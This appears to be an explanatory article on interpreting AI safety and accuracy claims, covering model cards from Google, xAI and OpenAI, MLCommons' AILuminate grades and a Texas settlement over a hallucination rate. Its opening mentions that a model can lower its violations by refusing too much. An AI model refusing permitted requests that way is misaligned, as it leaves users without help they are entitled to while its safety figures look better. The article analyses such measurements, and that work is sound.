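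Many safety claims leave out unjustified refusals, but Google reports them in the cards because a model can avoid violations by refusing too much. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points. Violations on the text safety test rose too, so the model didn't simply trade a few more violations for fewer unjustified refusals.

The changes from successive cards can't reliably be added, because Google DeepMind says it has improved its evaluations and warns that results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. On the multilingual test, adding −0.48 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and +5.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash would make 3.8 about 4.9 points worse than 3.6. A customer upgrading from 3.6 to 3.8 would need a new comparison of those two models.

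Reporting the failure rates solves most of this problem, provided they have enough digits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports violation rates, but some appear as 0.00. As a proportion of all cases, 0.00 could mean any rate below 0.5%. Two models could therefore both score 0.00 even if one fails 50 times as often as the other, and readers couldn't calculate that ratio from the reported rates.

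### GPT-5.6: "roughly 60%"

The claim in OpenAI's August update is more careful than the older ones. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by "roughly 60%" compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts, and that the improvement was statistically significant. The failure is clearly defined as a factual error identified by an AI grader with web access. The measure must be the failure ratio, which is about 0.4. "Roughly" is appropriate because a true cut of 55% leaves 45% of the errors and a cut of 65% leaves 35%, so the share that remains is less certain than the round number suggests.

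That sentence leaves out the unit, so anyone who repeats it should first check OpenAI's chart for whether the 60% refers to errors per claim or per response.

A writer should also give the release month of both the model and the baseline, because different versions can share a name. Two models are called GPT-5.6 Sol, one released in July and one in August. The 60% figure applies to the August version in ChatGPT, but people using Sol in Codex still had the July version when OpenAI published the result. The baseline can also change, because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model.

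OpenAI also chose prompts on which models were especially likely to make factual errors. With these details, the claim would read: "On ChatGPT prompts that rely heavily on facts, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 60% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant." The writer would then add both rates, or replace "answers with a factual error" with "false claims per claim made" if the 60% refers to that rate.

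Another check is whether the developer adjusted the scores, as OpenAI did for the health results in the same update. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI corrects for length. Sol's gain over GPT-5.5 Instant is 3.6 points with the correction (from 51.4 to 55.0) and 1.2 points without it (from 50.9 to 52.1). The correction is reasonable because Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter, and OpenAI reports both versions. But comparing an adjusted score for one model with an unadjusted score for the other would give a gain of either 0.7 or 4.1 points.

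### Grades against a reference system

An outside body can make claims comparable by choosing the baseline itself. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, does this with its AILuminate benchmark, which covers 12 kinds of hazard. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, and a set of AI graders counts the responses that violate the benchmark's standard. Most of its grades are ranges of the failure ratio, with a reference system as the baseline. The last column shows these ranges as violation rates, assuming the reference system violates the standard 2% of the time.

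| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |

According to MLCommons, the reference combines the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A better grade therefore means that a system is safer than a good small model, not that it is safe in absolute terms. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that MLCommons acknowledged this limit at the launch. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one, a system could drop a grade without changing.

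A grade also cannot support a relative claim about two versions of one model. In the example, a developer that cut violations from 2.9% to 1.1% would reduce them by 62% but stay at "Good". A further cut to 0.9%, a reduction of only 18%, would earn "Very Good". The violation rates of two systems graded "Very Good" could differ almost tenfold.

The top grade is also sensitive to chance and grading errors. On 12,000 prompts with one response each, the 0.1% limit is 12 failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.12% would fall below that limit nearly a quarter of the time. If the graders wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of good responses, even a perfect system would usually miss the grade.

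The current safety test is version 1.0, and a separate jailbreak test is still a draft, version 0.5. The draft measures resilience as the loss of safety between ordinary prompts and attacks, which can mislead on its own. For example, one model's violation rate might rise from 40% to 50% under attack, and another's from 1% to 15%. The first loses less safety, whether the loss is measured as a difference or a ratio of failure rates, but the second is much safer with or without an attack.

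MLCommons requires anyone who advertises a grade to name the language, the full benchmark, its version and the system tested, and to give the date on which they looked up the result. Developers could follow the same rule when reporting their own tests, and also state the two failure rates.

### A hallucination rate in Texas

Advertising a failure rate can also bring legal trouble. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals.

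Pieces paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agreement requires Pieces to explain what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it earlier. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

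The same checks apply to this claim, although it gives a single rate rather than a comparison. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. That is the same limit of 1 per 100,000, so a reader would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe". The advertised phrase, as the attorney general quoted it, also leaves out the unit. If the unit is a statement and a typical note contains 20 of them, a rate of 1 per 100,000 means one severe error in every 5,000 notes.

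Either way, the claim needs a lot of evidence. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. To then advertise that its next version produces half as many, it would need about 4.7 million outputs from each version.
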